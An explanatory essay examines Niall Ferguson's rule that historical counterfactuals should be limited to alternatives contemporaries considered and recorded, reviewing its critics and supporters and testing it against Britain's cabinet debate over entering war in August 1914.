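# Limiting historical counterfactuals to alternatives that contemporaries considered

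## What is a historical counterfactual, and why limit which ones count?

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. One example is "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had come home alive from Sarajevo in June 1914, Europe would not have gone to war that summer." Historians, political scientists and lawyers make such claims when they argue about causes or judge decisions, though many historians hold the practice in contempt. Niall Ferguson defended it in the essay collection *Virtual History* (1997), but he argued that historians should take seriously only those alternatives that people at the time considered and left a record of considering. Scholars have argued about that limit ever since.

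### The parts of a counterfactual

The antecedent of a counterfactual is its "if" part, the change to the past, such as the archduke surviving. The consequent is its "then" part, what the author says would have followed, such as no war that summer. A reader can doubt one part and accept the other. For example, a reader may grant that the archduke could easily have lived and still think that some other crisis would have set off the same war.

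In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), a mostly hostile review of two of Ferguson's books, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow points out that the archduke's survival is easy to imagine. An accomplice of Gavrilo Princip, the assassin, had already attacked the archduke on his way to the city hall and missed. Later, the cars at the head of the procession took a wrong turn and had to back up, and the archduke's car stopped in front of the bar Princip had just left. If the procession had kept to its route, or if someone had halted it after the first attack, Princip would have had no target. Such a change is a minimal rewrite, the smallest credible change to the past that makes the counterfactual's "if" clause true. Lebow takes the idea from the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote about it in 1905.

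To judge how much Ronald Reagan mattered to the end of the cold war, a historian has to find some way to remove him from the 1980s. Lebow thinks it far more plausible to suppose that the bullet John Hinckley fired at Reagan in 1981 lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to devise a chain of events in which he loses the 1980 election. In general, he says, a counterfactual is more plausible when it requires fewer and smaller changes and when the consequent comes sooner after the antecedent.

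A small change is not enough to make a counterfactual count, however. The French philosopher Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been different, Roman history would have gone differently. Ferguson mocks this as a trivial change with absurdly large results. Lebow accepts that small changes can have large results, but objects that this one is made up, because nothing in the situation gives any reason why Cleopatra should have been less attractive.

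A miracle counterfactual, a term that Lebow credits to the political scientist James Fearon, starts from a condition that could not realistically have come about and is used to test a theory. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin give the example that if the Bosnians had been dolphins, NATO would never have allowed their slaughter. This is a way to ask whether NATO was slow to intervene because many of the victims were Muslims. John Mueller argues that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons, since both were fairly content with the world as it was and both remembered the Second World War. Lebow counts this as a miracle counterfactual too, because removing the weapons from history would mean rewriting a century of science and politics.

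### Causes and the but-for test

Saying that X caused Y suggests a counterfactual: other things being equal, Y would not have happened without X. The but-for test turns this into a question, "But for X, would Y have happened?"

Lebow shows how often historians rely on counterfactuals without saying so. E. H. Carr, the British historian of the Soviet Union, was among the best-known opponents of counterfactuals, yet he also held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. British and French appeasement clearly failed to stop Hitler, but the standard lesson of the 1930s also assumes that a firmer policy would have stopped him. Historians have been able to investigate this counterfactual because the German documents bear on when, if ever, he could still have been deterred.

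Philosophers have described another way to establish causes, and Ferguson explains why historians can seldom use it. David Hume held that we may call X the cause of Y only after seeing a long series of events like X followed by events like Y. In the twentieth century Carl Hempel refined this into the covering-law model, in which every causal statement rests on a general law drawn from repeated observation. But the French Revolution happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with a different king. For similar reasons, Karl Popper doubted that historians could establish laws like those of physics. He still thought history had causes, and argued that to find the conditions behind a trend, we have to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. Ferguson concludes that historians who want to discuss causes without appealing to laws have to use counterfactuals, if only to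 test their hypotheses.

Lawyers arrived at the same idea in a different way. A fire has many conditions, including the presence of oxygen, and a court needs to know which of them made the difference. So it asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal theorists Ferguson relies on here, recommend this test but admit it has limits. If two men shoot a third at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him, then neither shot was necessary for his death, and a court that applied the test mechanically would acquit both men.

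The test has a particular problem in history because the outcome is often vague. The philosopher Patrick Gardiner asked whether the shots on the Paris boulevards caused the 1848 revolution in France. The question could mean whether, without the shots, the revolution would have broken out on the same day, or whether it would have broken out sooner or later. A historian can reasonably answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the dispute can't be settled until someone specifies which is meant.

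### The case against all what-ifs

Carr's objection to counterfactuals is the one people remember, because he called them a "parlour game". He thought historians should record what people did, not what they failed to do. He also distrusted the motive. He thought people who had suffered from the Bolshevik victory were imagining the pleasanter things that might have happened, much as students with poor degrees like to believe that examinations are a lottery. He noticed that nobody gives earnest talks on whether the Wars of the Roses were inevitable. Wishful thinking is a real hazard of counterfactual history, but it doesn't make the claims false, since people who resent a defeat may still be right about why it happened. Carr conceded in the same Cambridge lectures that exposing the source of a belief does not refute it.

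The English Marxist historian E. P. Thompson dismissed "counterfactual fictions" as "unhistorical shit" in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978). The phrase offers little argument against counterfactuals, which were not the polemic's main subject. Jacobin's *E. P. Thompson Saw the Unmaking of the Working Class* (2024) recounts that Thompson's target was the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who had called history a "process without a subject", and that Thompson was defending what he called historical logic.

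Philosophers gave better reasons for distrusting counterfactuals. Benedetto Croce, the Italian idealist, complained that the historian who says "if" arbitrarily divides facts into necessary ones, which stay, and accidental ones, which he may delete. Croce compared this with a man who wonders how his life would have gone had he never met a certain person. The man pictures himself unchanged, forgetting that the meeting helped to make him who he is. Historians can make the same mistake when they remove a king or a battle and leave everything else as it was. Croce's warning is a good one, and a careful author can heed it by working out what else the change would have altered.

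The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott went furthest. According to the New Testament, St Paul escaped from Damascus when his friends let him down from the city walls. Oakeshott granted that if Paul's enemies had caught and killed him there, Christianity might never have become the centre of European civilisation, so one could attribute its spread to his escape. But he said that anyone who does this has stopped doing history. He held that dividing events into essential and incidental ones belongs to science, and he called bringing it into the study of the past "a monstrous incursion".

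Oakeshott's prohibition on counterfactuals follows from what he meant by history. Alexander Macfie, reviewing *Experience and its Modes*, the 1933 book in which Oakeshott set out his view, explains that for Oakeshott the historian's past is a construction, made up entirely of what present evidence obliges us to believe. No evidence obliges anyone to believe that St Paul died at Damascus, so that possibility has no place in it. The position is consistent, but Macfie, who admires the argument as philosophy, doubts that any working historian could live by it. Ferguson objects that it leaves history with no causes and effects at all. A historian who wants to make causal claims therefore cannot adopt it.

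Ferguson blames much of the hostility to counterfactuals on determinism, which in this debate loosely means the view that, given what came before, nothing else could have happened. A determinist in this sense need not believe that history has a purpose or that God planned it. Carr's definition was milder still. He said that everything has causes and could have happened differently only if something in the causes had been different. One can accept that and still ask what-ifs, because a counterfactual's antecedent is a difference in the causes. Determinism also cannot explain all of the hostility, since Croce firmly opposed the materialist determinism that Ferguson ascribes to Carr and Thompson, yet wanted what-ifs kept out of history.

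Hindsight bias has much the same effect on people who hold no theory of history. It is the tendency to judge a known outcome as having been more likely than people thought beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. Lebow's examples are the peace between Egypt and Israel and the end of the cold war, which experts thought improbable until they happened and afterwards often described as all but inevitable.

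Lebow believes that counterfactuals can loosen this grip, and he and Tetlock tested this on foreign policy specialists. They asked one group how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group answered the same questions after reading about three moments at which the crisis might have turned, and a third group also read an argument for why each turn was plausible. The more the experts had read about the alternatives, the less inevitable the course of the crisis seemed to them. Lebow admits that the remedy sets one bias against another, since people overrate the likelihood of any scenario they picture vividly. If describing an alternative is enough to make it seem likelier, a historian who writes well can make almost any outcome look like a fluke, so it matters a good deal which alternatives he is entitled to describe.

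### Too many alternatives

Ferguson thinks the serious problem is that there is no limit to the number of alternatives a historian could consider. He compares the historian to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who faces an endless series of forking paths, and he reads Croce as seeing this as the main flaw of the whole approach. Most of the alternatives are silly. Ferguson says nobody sensible asks how 1848 would have gone if all the Parisians had grown wings. But a scholar who rules out that question needs a reason that also settles harder cases, such as a French king who offers reforms a week earlier.

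The but-for test does not limit which counterfactuals count, as a story Carr told for a different purpose shows. Jones, driving home from a party after too much to drink, in a car with defective brakes, comes to a blind corner and kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Without the drink, the defective brakes or the blind corner, Robinson might well have lived. He would also have lived if he hadn't wanted a cigarette, so the cigarettes pass the test as easily as the drink does. Carr kept the drink, the brakes and the corner because they help to explain other road deaths, and dismissed the cigarettes as an accident from which nobody could learn anything general. That is a sensible way to choose among causes, but it doesn't help us decide whether Jones might really have taken a taxi.

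Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, came closer to a usable limit on which counterfactuals count. He compared the historian to a detective, who ignores the infinitely many logically possible explanations and investigates only those with some initial plausibility. Ferguson adopts this as his starting point. But the comparison doesn't explain how the historian can tell what was plausible, and two scholars with different views of human nature, or of 1914, will draw the line in different places. A defender and a critic of the Kaiser can each find the other's counterfactuals absurd and have no common ground for settling the disagreement.

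Ferguson's rule is meant to let the people of the time, rather than the historian, decide which counterfactuals count. Lebow, who returned to the subject in *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), thinks the rule a "straitjacket". Richard Evans, a British historian of modern Germany, is a more thorough sceptic, and his *Altered Pasts* (2013) attacks most of the genre, including Ferguson's contributions. Jack Levy, an American political scientist who wrote about the method in 2008 and 2015, shares Lebow's belief that counterfactuals are indispensable to explaining wars and other single events, and has his own views on what makes one sound.

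## What does Ferguson's rule say, and what are his reasons?

Near the end of his introduction to *Virtual History*, Ferguson asks how a historian can tell probable might-have-beens from improbable ones. His answer, which he calls "very simple", is that historians should treat "as plausible or probable only those alternatives" that, as evidence from the period shows, "contemporaries actually considered". Two paragraphs later he adds that contemporaries must have put the alternative on paper "(or some other form of record)", that the record must have survived, and that historians must have accepted it as a valid source.

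An alternative therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. Somebody at the time contemplated it.
2. Somebody recorded that contemplation.
3. The record survives.
4. Historians accept the record as a valid source.

The consideration test requires that somebody contemplated the alternative, and the record test covers the other three conditions. Ferguson does not separate the two, but the consideration test is a claim about which alternatives were plausible, while the record test limits which ones historians may discuss. If a minister burns his diary, the policy he was pondering becomes harder to discover but no less possible. Ferguson concedes that chance decides which documents survive, and his reason for the record test is that it makes counterfactual history "practicable". He was still defending the test twenty years later in the *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*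 by Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), an online exchange between historians and political scientists.

Ferguson does not explain what makes a source valid. Presumably he means that it passes the ordinary criticism historians apply to any document, but that test can be hard to apply. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials for a book on cold war crises, but found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's main decisions. Khrushchev told various officials what he thought would win their support, so a note by one of them might faithfully record what he said but be a poor guide to the options he was weighing.

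### What was wrong with earlier what-ifs

Ferguson arrived at his rule after reading other people's counterfactuals, most of which he thought were bad. He shows that several contributors to J. C. Squire's collection *If It Happened Otherwise*, published in the early 1930s, were really asking how Europe could have avoided the First World War. The French writer André Maurois imagined Britain keeping its American colonies, so that a united Anglo-America could guarantee the security of France. Winston Churchill imagined the South winning at Gettysburg and ended with a similar transatlantic partnership. The German biographer Emil Ludwig imagined that the Emperor Frederick III, who died in 1888 after ninety-nine days on the throne, had lived and made an alliance with Britain. Ferguson calls this "retrospective wishful thinking".

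He finds the same fault in *If I Had Been*, a later collection in which each contributor takes the place of a statesman and avoids his mistakes. One of them, as the Japanese prime minister Tojo, wins the war by attacking the British and Dutch empires but not Pearl Harbor. Ferguson objects that the contributors argue more from what we know about the consequences than from "the options and data actually available" to the statesmen. Here he writes "available", which is broader than "considered", since a statesman may fail to notice an option available to him.

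In Ferguson's view, economic historians made a different mistake. Robert Fogel calculated that without railways, the national product of the United States in 1890 would have been only slightly smaller. Ferguson calls the scenario anachronistic, because Americans of the time generally argued about where to build railways and hardly ever about whether to. He allows that Fogel has a good defence, which is that he was measuring how much railways contributed to growth and never claimed that the United States might have done without them.

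The consideration test works well against anachronism but less well against wishful thinking, because a historian can still choose the alternative he would have liked from those people considered. German liberals had hoped for a great deal from Frederick III, so Ludwig could probably have found documents to support his starting point, but his happy ending would have been just as wishful.

### The argument from recorded thought

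Ferguson speaks of a "double rationale", by which he means two reasons for doing counterfactual history at all. Each of them also leads him to an argument for limiting it. One argument concerns what history is about, and it goes roughly like this:

1. What we call the past was once the future, and the people of the past knew no more about their future than we know about ours.
2. Most of them had more than one possible future in mind.
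3. Until one of those futures came about, it was no more real than the others.
4. All history is the history of recorded thought.
5. Historians must therefore give equal significance to every outcome that people thought about.

Ferguson put it more plainly in an interview shortly before the book came out. He told Griffiths (1997), in *The virtual past master*, that people did not know what was going to happen but "had a number of plausible scenarios in their heads". Often the one that came true was not the one they had thought most plausible. A historian who forgets this reads the outcome back into earlier events. The nineteenth-century German historian Leopold von Ranke wanted to describe the past "as it actually was", and Ferguson argues that to do so we have to know how it wasn't but might have been.

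The first three steps are hard to dispute. Ferguson allows for exceptions, since some people had no interest in the future and others felt sure they knew it. In one of the epigraphs to Ferguson's introduction, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga similarly says that a historian who speaks of Salamis, the sea battle the Greeks won in 480 BC, must speak as if the Persians might still win.

The claim that all history is the history of recorded thought is much more contentious. The idea comes from the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who held that historians "re-enact" the thoughts of people in the past. Ferguson added the word "recorded". Collingwood did not use the idea to defend counterfactuals. He held that the past is necessary and only the future is possible, and Ferguson complains that this leaves no room for discussing alternatives.

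Ferguson argues that historians should attend to every outcome people thought about, but his rule also excludes the outcomes they didn't consider. That exclusion follows only if nothing belongs to history except what people thought and recorded, and he doesn't believe that. He writes that until the late nineteenth century the weather was probably the main influence on most people's well-being. A drought ruins a harvest whether or not anyone wrote down that it might come, and a historian can sensibly ask what would have happened if it had rained.

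Ferguson's call for "equal significance" is also strange. Suppose nine ministers in a council of ten expect peace and the tenth fears war. A historian who treats both expectations as equally probable ignores most of the evidence in the documents, yet Ferguson says a few paragraphs earlier that he wants to calculate probabilities. He goes further and says that historians should give the possibilities people contemplated greater importance than an outcome nobody anticipated, even if that outcome happened. This makes no sense as a measure of likelihood, because an event that took place was at least possible.

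The rule makes much better sense as advice about explaining what people did, because people can't act on a prospect that has never occurred to them. In Lebow's example from the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev thought him a weak president, and that a firmer stand at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin would have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba. So Kennedy thought he had to compel Khrushchev to remove them. Evidence that appeared in the Gorbachev years suggested the opposite, that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. Kennedy's counterfactual was apparently false, yet no one can explain his conduct without it. Someone's belief in an alternative is a reason to study it, but it doesn't show that the alternative was likely.

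### The argument from causes

Ferguson's other argument starts from the but-for test:

1. A historian who applies the test has to imagine a past without the supposed cause, and should keep to plausible pasts.
2. To call a past plausible is to make a judgement about probability, and only historical evidence can support that judgement.
3. The relevant evidence is what people at the time said about their future, in statements that survive.
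4. The historian should therefore keep to alternatives that people at the time recorded.

Ferguson's argument is weakest where it moves from historical evidence in general to contemporaries' statements about the future. In summing up his rationale, he says only that judgements of probability need historical evidence, which few people would deny. In his closing pages, he says that historians can infer the probability of a scenario "only from such statements by contemporaries about the future as have survived". But a historian who wants to know whether a besieged town could have held out for another month will look at the granary accounts, the size of the garrison and the state of the walls as well as the commander's letters. If the accounts show that there was bread for six weeks, a gloomy letter from the commander is better evidence of his nerve than of the town's chances.

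The but-for test doesn't require that anyone considered the alternative, either. Suppose a farmhand leaves a lit lamp in a hay barn and the barn burns down. A court asks whether the barn would have burned if he had put the lamp out. The question still applies if putting it out never crossed his mind, since the owner blames him for not thinking of it. Historians who blame a government for negligence argue the same way.

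Ferguson presents the rule as a reply to people who say we lack the knowledge to answer counterfactual questions because they depend on facts that never existed. The rule helps a historian choose a question more than it helps answer one. A memorandum may show that a king thought of calling a parliament a year earlier, and it may record his guess about how the parliament would have behaved. That guess is useful, but the historian still has to use the usual evidence to work out what the parliament would have done: the members' interests, their past conduct and the state of the country.

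In discussing dice, Ferguson touches on a better reason to care about what people considered. A run of sixes doesn't change the odds on the next throw, but people remember their past and may act differently because of it. A politician who has twice backed down from a fight may go to war the third time because of the earlier humiliations, so anyone estimating the odds has to know how he sees his own past. Ferguson also cites the philosopher William Dray's remark that people in the past did not always act on principles we would call rational. If so, a historian who reasons only from a statesman's circumstances may credit him with choices he would never have made. This is a good reason to consult the records whenever an alternative depends on somebody's decision, but not to make them the only evidence.

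### Berlin, Bloch and Trevor-Roper

Before stating his rule, Ferguson quotes Isaiah Berlin, the French medievalist Marc Bloch and the Oxford historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who all believed that historians have to think about what might have happened. None of them proposes the rule in the passages he quotes.

Berlin is the furthest from Ferguson's rule. He wanted historians to separate what could have happened from what could not, as judges and juries do, but by a sense of "what men, being men, could have done or been". Historians bring this understanding of human behaviour to the documents from outside. They could therefore decide that a frightened general might well have surrendered, even if there is no sign that he thought of surrendering.

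Ferguson offers "we are concerned with possibilities which seemed probable in the past" as another way of putting Berlin's point, but it is a new point, because it moves the judgement from the historian to the people he is studying. Ferguson credits it to Bloch, who used the example of a die. Before the throw, each number has one chance in six, and once the die has landed there is no probability left to calculate. A historian who asks how probable a past event was has to imagine himself in the time before it and estimate its chances "as they appeared upon the eve of its realisation".

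The word "appeared" brings Bloch closer to the rule than Berlin is. Bloch wants the historian to forget the result and judge with the knowledge available the day before. But the historian still does the judging. The die would have six faces even if the gambler had only ever thought about three of them. A historian judging from the eve of a battle could notice an undefended bridge that neither commander had seen, and this would not be hindsight if anyone there could have seen it.

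Trevor-Roper gives Ferguson the most support. In the lecture Ferguson quotes, Trevor-Roper said that there are real alternatives at any given moment in history, and that we learn from the past only if we live for a moment as people did then, with their problems still unsolved. In a longer excerpt, which Ferguson quotes in his contribution to the forum with Elman and colleagues, Trevor-Roper says that lost possibilities help to explain people's motives. This fits the argument from recorded thought very well. But he also wants historians to consider "the total pattern of forces whose pressure created the event", and people caught up in events seldom see the whole pattern.

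Trevor-Roper also proposed counterfactuals without documents showing that contemporaries had considered them. He asked whether a wiser king than Charles I or James II could have kept an authoritarian monarchy in England, and suggested that if Charles had been granted a few more years, his opponents in Parliament might have grown too old to resist him. Ferguson thinks this a serious and brilliant suggestion, free of wishful thinking, though he complains that Trevor-Roper offered only the sketchiest evidence. The idea depends on the ages of the members and the example of other European monarchies, and it would be just as interesting if nobody in the 1640s had thought of it.

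### A statistician's reason for liking the rule

The statistician Andrew Gelman praised the rule in a 2005 blog post, *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history*, because it reminded him of the way statisticians define a cause.

Suppose that a woman with a headache either takes a pill or doesn't. Write Y(1) for the number of hours the headache will last if she takes the pill, and Y(0) for the number of hours it will last if she doesn't. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and they define the effect of the pill on her as the difference between them:

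effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

If her headache would last two hours with the pill and five hours without it, the effect is 2 − 5 = −3, so the pill shortens her headache by three hours. But she can't both take the pill and not take it, so one of the two numbers will always be missing and nobody can observe the effect directly. *Two Objections to the Potential Outcomes Framework of Causality*, a post on a Harvard blog, describes this as the framework's basic difficulty and says that researchers can estimate effects only under certain well-defined conditions.

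The usual solution is an experiment with many patients. The researchers toss a coin for each patient and give the pill to those who get heads. Because the coin toss has nothing to do with how bad anyone's headache is, the two groups will be much alike on average, and the difference between their average results is an estimate of the pill's average effect. Donald Rubin developed this framework in a series of papers in the 1970s, and it is often called the Rubin causal model.

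Gelman describes Ferguson's rule as a potentially rigorous extension of Rubin's model. Historians have no trial protocol listing the treatments, so they must use the records to find out which alternatives were reasonable. The choice matters because an event's effect depends on what it is compared with. A pill may save three hours compared with taking nothing, but none compared with a cup of coffee. Similarly, the effect of a king's refusal to reform depends on whether the alternative was to grant the reforms, postpone them or abdicate. Under Ferguson's rule, the historian must name the comparison and choose it from the alternatives that contemporaries considered.

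In another post, *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, Gelman prefers to speak of potential outcomes, not necessarily counterfactuals, because researchers can write them down before the experiment, when any of them might still happen. Ferguson makes much the same point about the past when he reminds historians that it was once the future, since none of the options was counterfactual before a decision was made.

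But the comparison doesn't justify the whole rule. Rubin's model requires that the patient could have gone without the pill, whether or not she ever thought of doing so, and in many trials the patients don't know what they have taken. The historian also can't compare the averages of two groups, because he has a single case. At best, he can learn from the documents what the alternative was, and he still has to estimate what would have followed from it.

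### What the wording leaves open

Ferguson's phrasing varies from one sentence to the next, and the differences matter when a historian tries to apply the rule.

Ferguson doesn't settle whose thoughts count. He usually writes "contemporaries", which could mean anybody alive at the time, but elsewhere he speaks of "informed contemporaries" and, in the same sentence, of "decision-makers". Gelman reads the rule narrowly, as covering the possible actions that the historical figures themselves were considering. Ferguson's remark in 2017 that many decision-makers "face real alternatives between which they consciously choose" also suggests the narrow reading. But if history is the history of all recorded thought, a pamphleteer's thoughts belong to it as much as a minister's. The broad reading could allow almost any scenario that a single pamphleteer had proposed, while the narrow one would exclude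 a policy that half the country was demanding if the cabinet never discussed it.

Ferguson's rule also leaves unclear whether contemporaries must have considered an action or only an outcome. He writes of "alternatives", "scenarios" and "outcomes thought about", and his book contains examples of each. Chapters on what would have happened if Britain had stood aside in 1914, or if Parliament had enacted Home Rule for Ireland in 1912, concern decisions. Another chapter, by the historian Diane Kunz, asks what would have happened if Kennedy had lived, which was not an option anyone in Dallas was weighing. That question meets the rule only if the rule covers outcomes, because many people had expected him to go on being president. Even then, it is a little odd to say they had considered his survival, since most had taken it for granted, and the outcomes people take for granted are often the most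 plausible alternatives and the least likely to be recorded.

It is unclear how much of a scenario the rule governs. Ferguson says that in each chapter the alternatives which people at the time saw as realistic "provide the essential starting point for the argument". If he means this literally, the rule limits the antecedent and leaves the consequences to the historian. If it also covered the consequences, his own afterword would break it. The afterword joins the book's what-ifs into a single history from 1646 to 1996, in which, as Griffiths reports, Michael Foot leads Labour to victory in 1983 and 1987 after Margaret Thatcher has lost the Falklands. No one in Charles I's England considered those outcomes. But if the rule covers only the starting point, an author can begin with a well-documented choice and then take the story wherever he likes.

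Finally, Ferguson doesn't say clearly whether consideration is necessary for plausibility, sufficient for it, or both. The word "only" makes it necessary, so an alternative nobody considered can't be plausible. But he also offers the rule as the way to distinguish probable alternatives from improbable ones, and tells historians to give equal significance to all the outcomes people thought about, which suggests that consideration is also sufficient. It can't be sufficient, because people also considered implausible outcomes. Polybius, the Greek historian of Rome's rise, wrote that floods, plagues and failed harvests periodically destroy much of the human race, and that civilisation then begins again from the survivors. His book is surviving evidence that he considered this prospect, but that doesn't make the drowning of the Roman republic a plausible alternative to its conquest of the Mediterranean.

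Ferguson's phrase "seen at the time as realistic" doesn't solve the problem, because people are often wrong about what is realistic. He himself observes that the theories on which people have based their predictions have often been defective. He also reports that the debate over the last years of the Weimar Republic has tended to show that Chancellor Brüning had no politically viable alternative to his deflationary policy between 1930 and 1932. Germans at the time proposed other policies, and the proposals survive. The historians who called them unworkable looked beyond the fact that someone had considered them and used other evidence to judge for themselves what the politics of the day would have allowed.

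## How does the rule work in practice, as in Britain's choice in August 1914?

In his own chapter of *Virtual History*, Ferguson asks what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the war in August 1914, when Germany went to war with Russia and France. This should be an easy case for his rule, because the British government took more than a week to decide, the ministers disagreed, and several of them kept notes.

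Most of the chapter is about how Britain came to fight. The alternative gets only a brief discussion at the end, according to the outline in *The Kaiser's European Union*, an entry in Uchronia, a bibliography of alternative histories. In that alternative, Britain stays out of the war, or its army reaches France later than it actually did. Germany quickly defeats France and dominates an economic union on the Continent, while Britain avoids the expense of a long war and keeps its empire. Ferguson returned to the idea in *The Pity of War* (1998), his book on the First World War. In 2014 he was still calling Britain's entry the "biggest error in modern history", according to Johnston's *A most surprising peacenik* (2014).

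### What the cabinet discussed

No treaty of alliance obliged Britain to fight for France or Russia. In the public lecture *Britain and 1914*, Bogdanor (2014) explains that the ententes Britain had signed with them settled colonial disagreements and committed it to very little else. In August 1914 the French appealed to Britain's honour and interests but never claimed a legal right to its help. The government could go to war only with the support of the cabinet, Parliament and the public.

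Herbert Asquith, the Liberal prime minister, did not at first expect Britain to fight. On 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, he wrote privately that "there seems to be no reason why we should be anything more than spectators". Zevin quotes this in *The Snuffer of Lamps*, along with a count by Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary. On 27 July Harcourt reckoned that eleven of the nineteen ministers belonged to a "Peace Party", which would break up the cabinet if necessary to keep Britain out of the war.

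Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and the German army was likely to march through the country. On 29 July the ministers decided that the guarantee did not require them to act. On 1 August the cabinet ruled out sending the army to Europe, at least for the moment. *Asquith's notes, 1 August 1914*, reproduced on the blog From the Heart of Europe, shows how divided the ministers were. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, wanted to mobilise immediately. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, threatened to resign if the cabinet committed itself to staying out at all costs. Asquith would have resigned with him, and he expected to lose John Morley and perhaps Sir John Simon if Britain fought.

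Asquith preferred to stay out of the war on certain conditions. On 2 August he told the German ambassador that Britain had no wish to intervene, and that Germany could make intervention impossible by leaving Belgium alone and keeping its fleet away from the north coast of France (From the Heart of Europe, *Asquith’s notes, 2 August 1914*). Lord Haldane, the lord chancellor, was among those pressing hardest for war. Young (2024) argues in *Lord Haldane and the July Crisis* that Haldane had decided early on that Germany meant to use the crisis to tip the balance of power in its favour.

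Young also shows, in *Conservative Leaders, Coalition and Britain’s Decision for War in 1914*, that some of the manoeuvring took place outside the cabinet room. Churchill used a friend, the Conservative MP F. E. Smith, to find out where the opposition stood. Smith replied on 31 July that the government could rely on his party's support, particularly if Germany invaded Belgium. On 2 August the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, wrote to Asquith urging him to support France and Russia, and did not mention Belgium. Young believes that a coalition of Conservatives and pro-war Liberals was a real possibility, and that it would have entered the war if Asquith's government had fallen. Keith Wilson argued in 1975 that the Conservatives' readiness to fight left the Liberal opponents of war without a tenable position, but Cameron Hazlehurst had earlier dismissed such claims about Law's letter as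 unfounded.

If Young is right, a vote for neutrality might not have kept Britain neutral. Had the peace party won on 1 August, Grey and Asquith would have resigned, and a new government might have declared war within days. This was not certain, since Young also finds that the Conservative leaders thought it better for a Liberal government to take the country to war. But this possibility means that the cabinet's best-documented alternative is not quite the one Ferguson's counterfactual assumes, in which Britain stays out of the war or at least enters late.

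### Applying the four conditions

Neutrality passes even the narrowest reading of the consideration test. It was a course of action contemplated by the people who had to decide, and for a time most of them may have preferred it. A late arrival of the army also passes. The cabinet had put off sending it, and Henry Wilson, the general staff officer who had planned its mobilisation, was lobbying frantically for it to mobilise at the same time as the French.

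Good records of the cabinet's discussions exist only because some ministers were indiscreet enough to write them down. Britain kept no official minutes of cabinet meetings until December 1916. Young (2018), in *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*, says that apart from Prime Minister Asquith's short reports to the King, historians have to rely on private papers, and that only the diary of the education minister, Jack Pease, is as detailed as Harcourt's journal. Harcourt sat next to Asquith and kept writing although colleagues warned him more than once to stop (Bodleian Library, *War or Peace?*, 2014). He wrote the journal in pencil in the margins and on the backs of Foreign Office telegrams, and kept notes that ministers had passed at meetings among its pages (*Lewis Harcourt's Political Journal 1914–16*, 2015).

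Harcourt's journal came to light only in 2008, eleven years after Ferguson published his chapter. Ferguson didn't need it, because Asquith's letters and other papers already showed that ministers had considered staying out. But if the journal had been the only evidence, neutrality would have failed the record test in 1997 and passed it in 2008, though nothing about 1914 had changed. Other papers survived by luck. On 31 July Churchill told his wife to lock up or burn a letter in which he hinted at the responsibilities he had taken on, and she ignored him.

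Historians also have to accept the record as valid, and on the proposed coalition they have accepted some of it and doubted the rest. The best account of the idea comes from Max Aitken, a Conservative MP who later became Lord Beaverbrook. He claimed to have been in the room when Smith passed on Churchill's question about whether the Conservatives would fill the places of ministers who resigned. Young warns that Aitken liked to put himself at the centre of events and sacrificed accuracy for drama, but he confirmed from the visitors' book of the country house where they met that Aitken was there. Churchill's memoirs mention the approach to Smith but leave out the coalition. Each man's book is reliable on some points but not others, and historians can identify the reliable points only by comparing it with other evidence.

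Nobody recorded whether Asquith, the prime minister, knew about the proposal. Churchill described telling him on 1 August that he meant to mobilise the navy. Asquith said nothing, but Churchill could tell "from his look that he was quite content". Young finds it easy to imagine Asquith giving similar silent approval to the coalition. If he gave it, he considered an alternative that the record test would rule out.

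### Where the scenario leaves the documents

The cabinet's papers show that Britain might have stood aside, but they can't show what Germany would have done next. Ferguson's scenario continues with a quick German victory over France, then a German-led customs union, and then a twentieth century without its worst disasters, and there is less evidence for each step than for the one before.

People at the time had at least planned for a quick German victory. Under the Schlieffen Plan, the German army was to defeat France before the slower Russians could deploy their forces. But planning for a quick victory did not mean expecting one, and informed people disagreed about how long the war would last. Haldane thought it might go on for years, though he presumably had in mind a war that Britain had joined. To judge whether the French could have held out alone, a historian has to study troop numbers,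 railways and the fighting itself. Lebow points out that Ferguson, elsewhere in *The Pity of War*, is only lukewarm about the idea that the British army saved France.

For the customs union, Ferguson relies on German war aims. In September 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved a programme that included a central European economic association. Its members, including France and Belgium, would be formally equal but under German leadership in practice. Under the programme, France would also have paid a heavy indemnity and Belgium would have become a vassal state. Ferguson answers that the programme dates from after Britain entered the war, and that Germany would have asked for less if Britain had stayed neutral. He has some evidence for this. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg offered, in return for British neutrality, to take no French territory in Europe and to respect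 Belgium's integrity after the war, provided that Belgium had not sided against Germany.

The July offer fits Ferguson's rule much better than the September programme, which describes a customs union but was written after Britain decided. Grey received the July offer before the decision and turned it down. But Bethmann Hollweg made the offer to obtain British neutrality and would not extend it to the French colonies, so the modest aims it describes may not have been sincere. Neither document shows that the other countries would have benefited.

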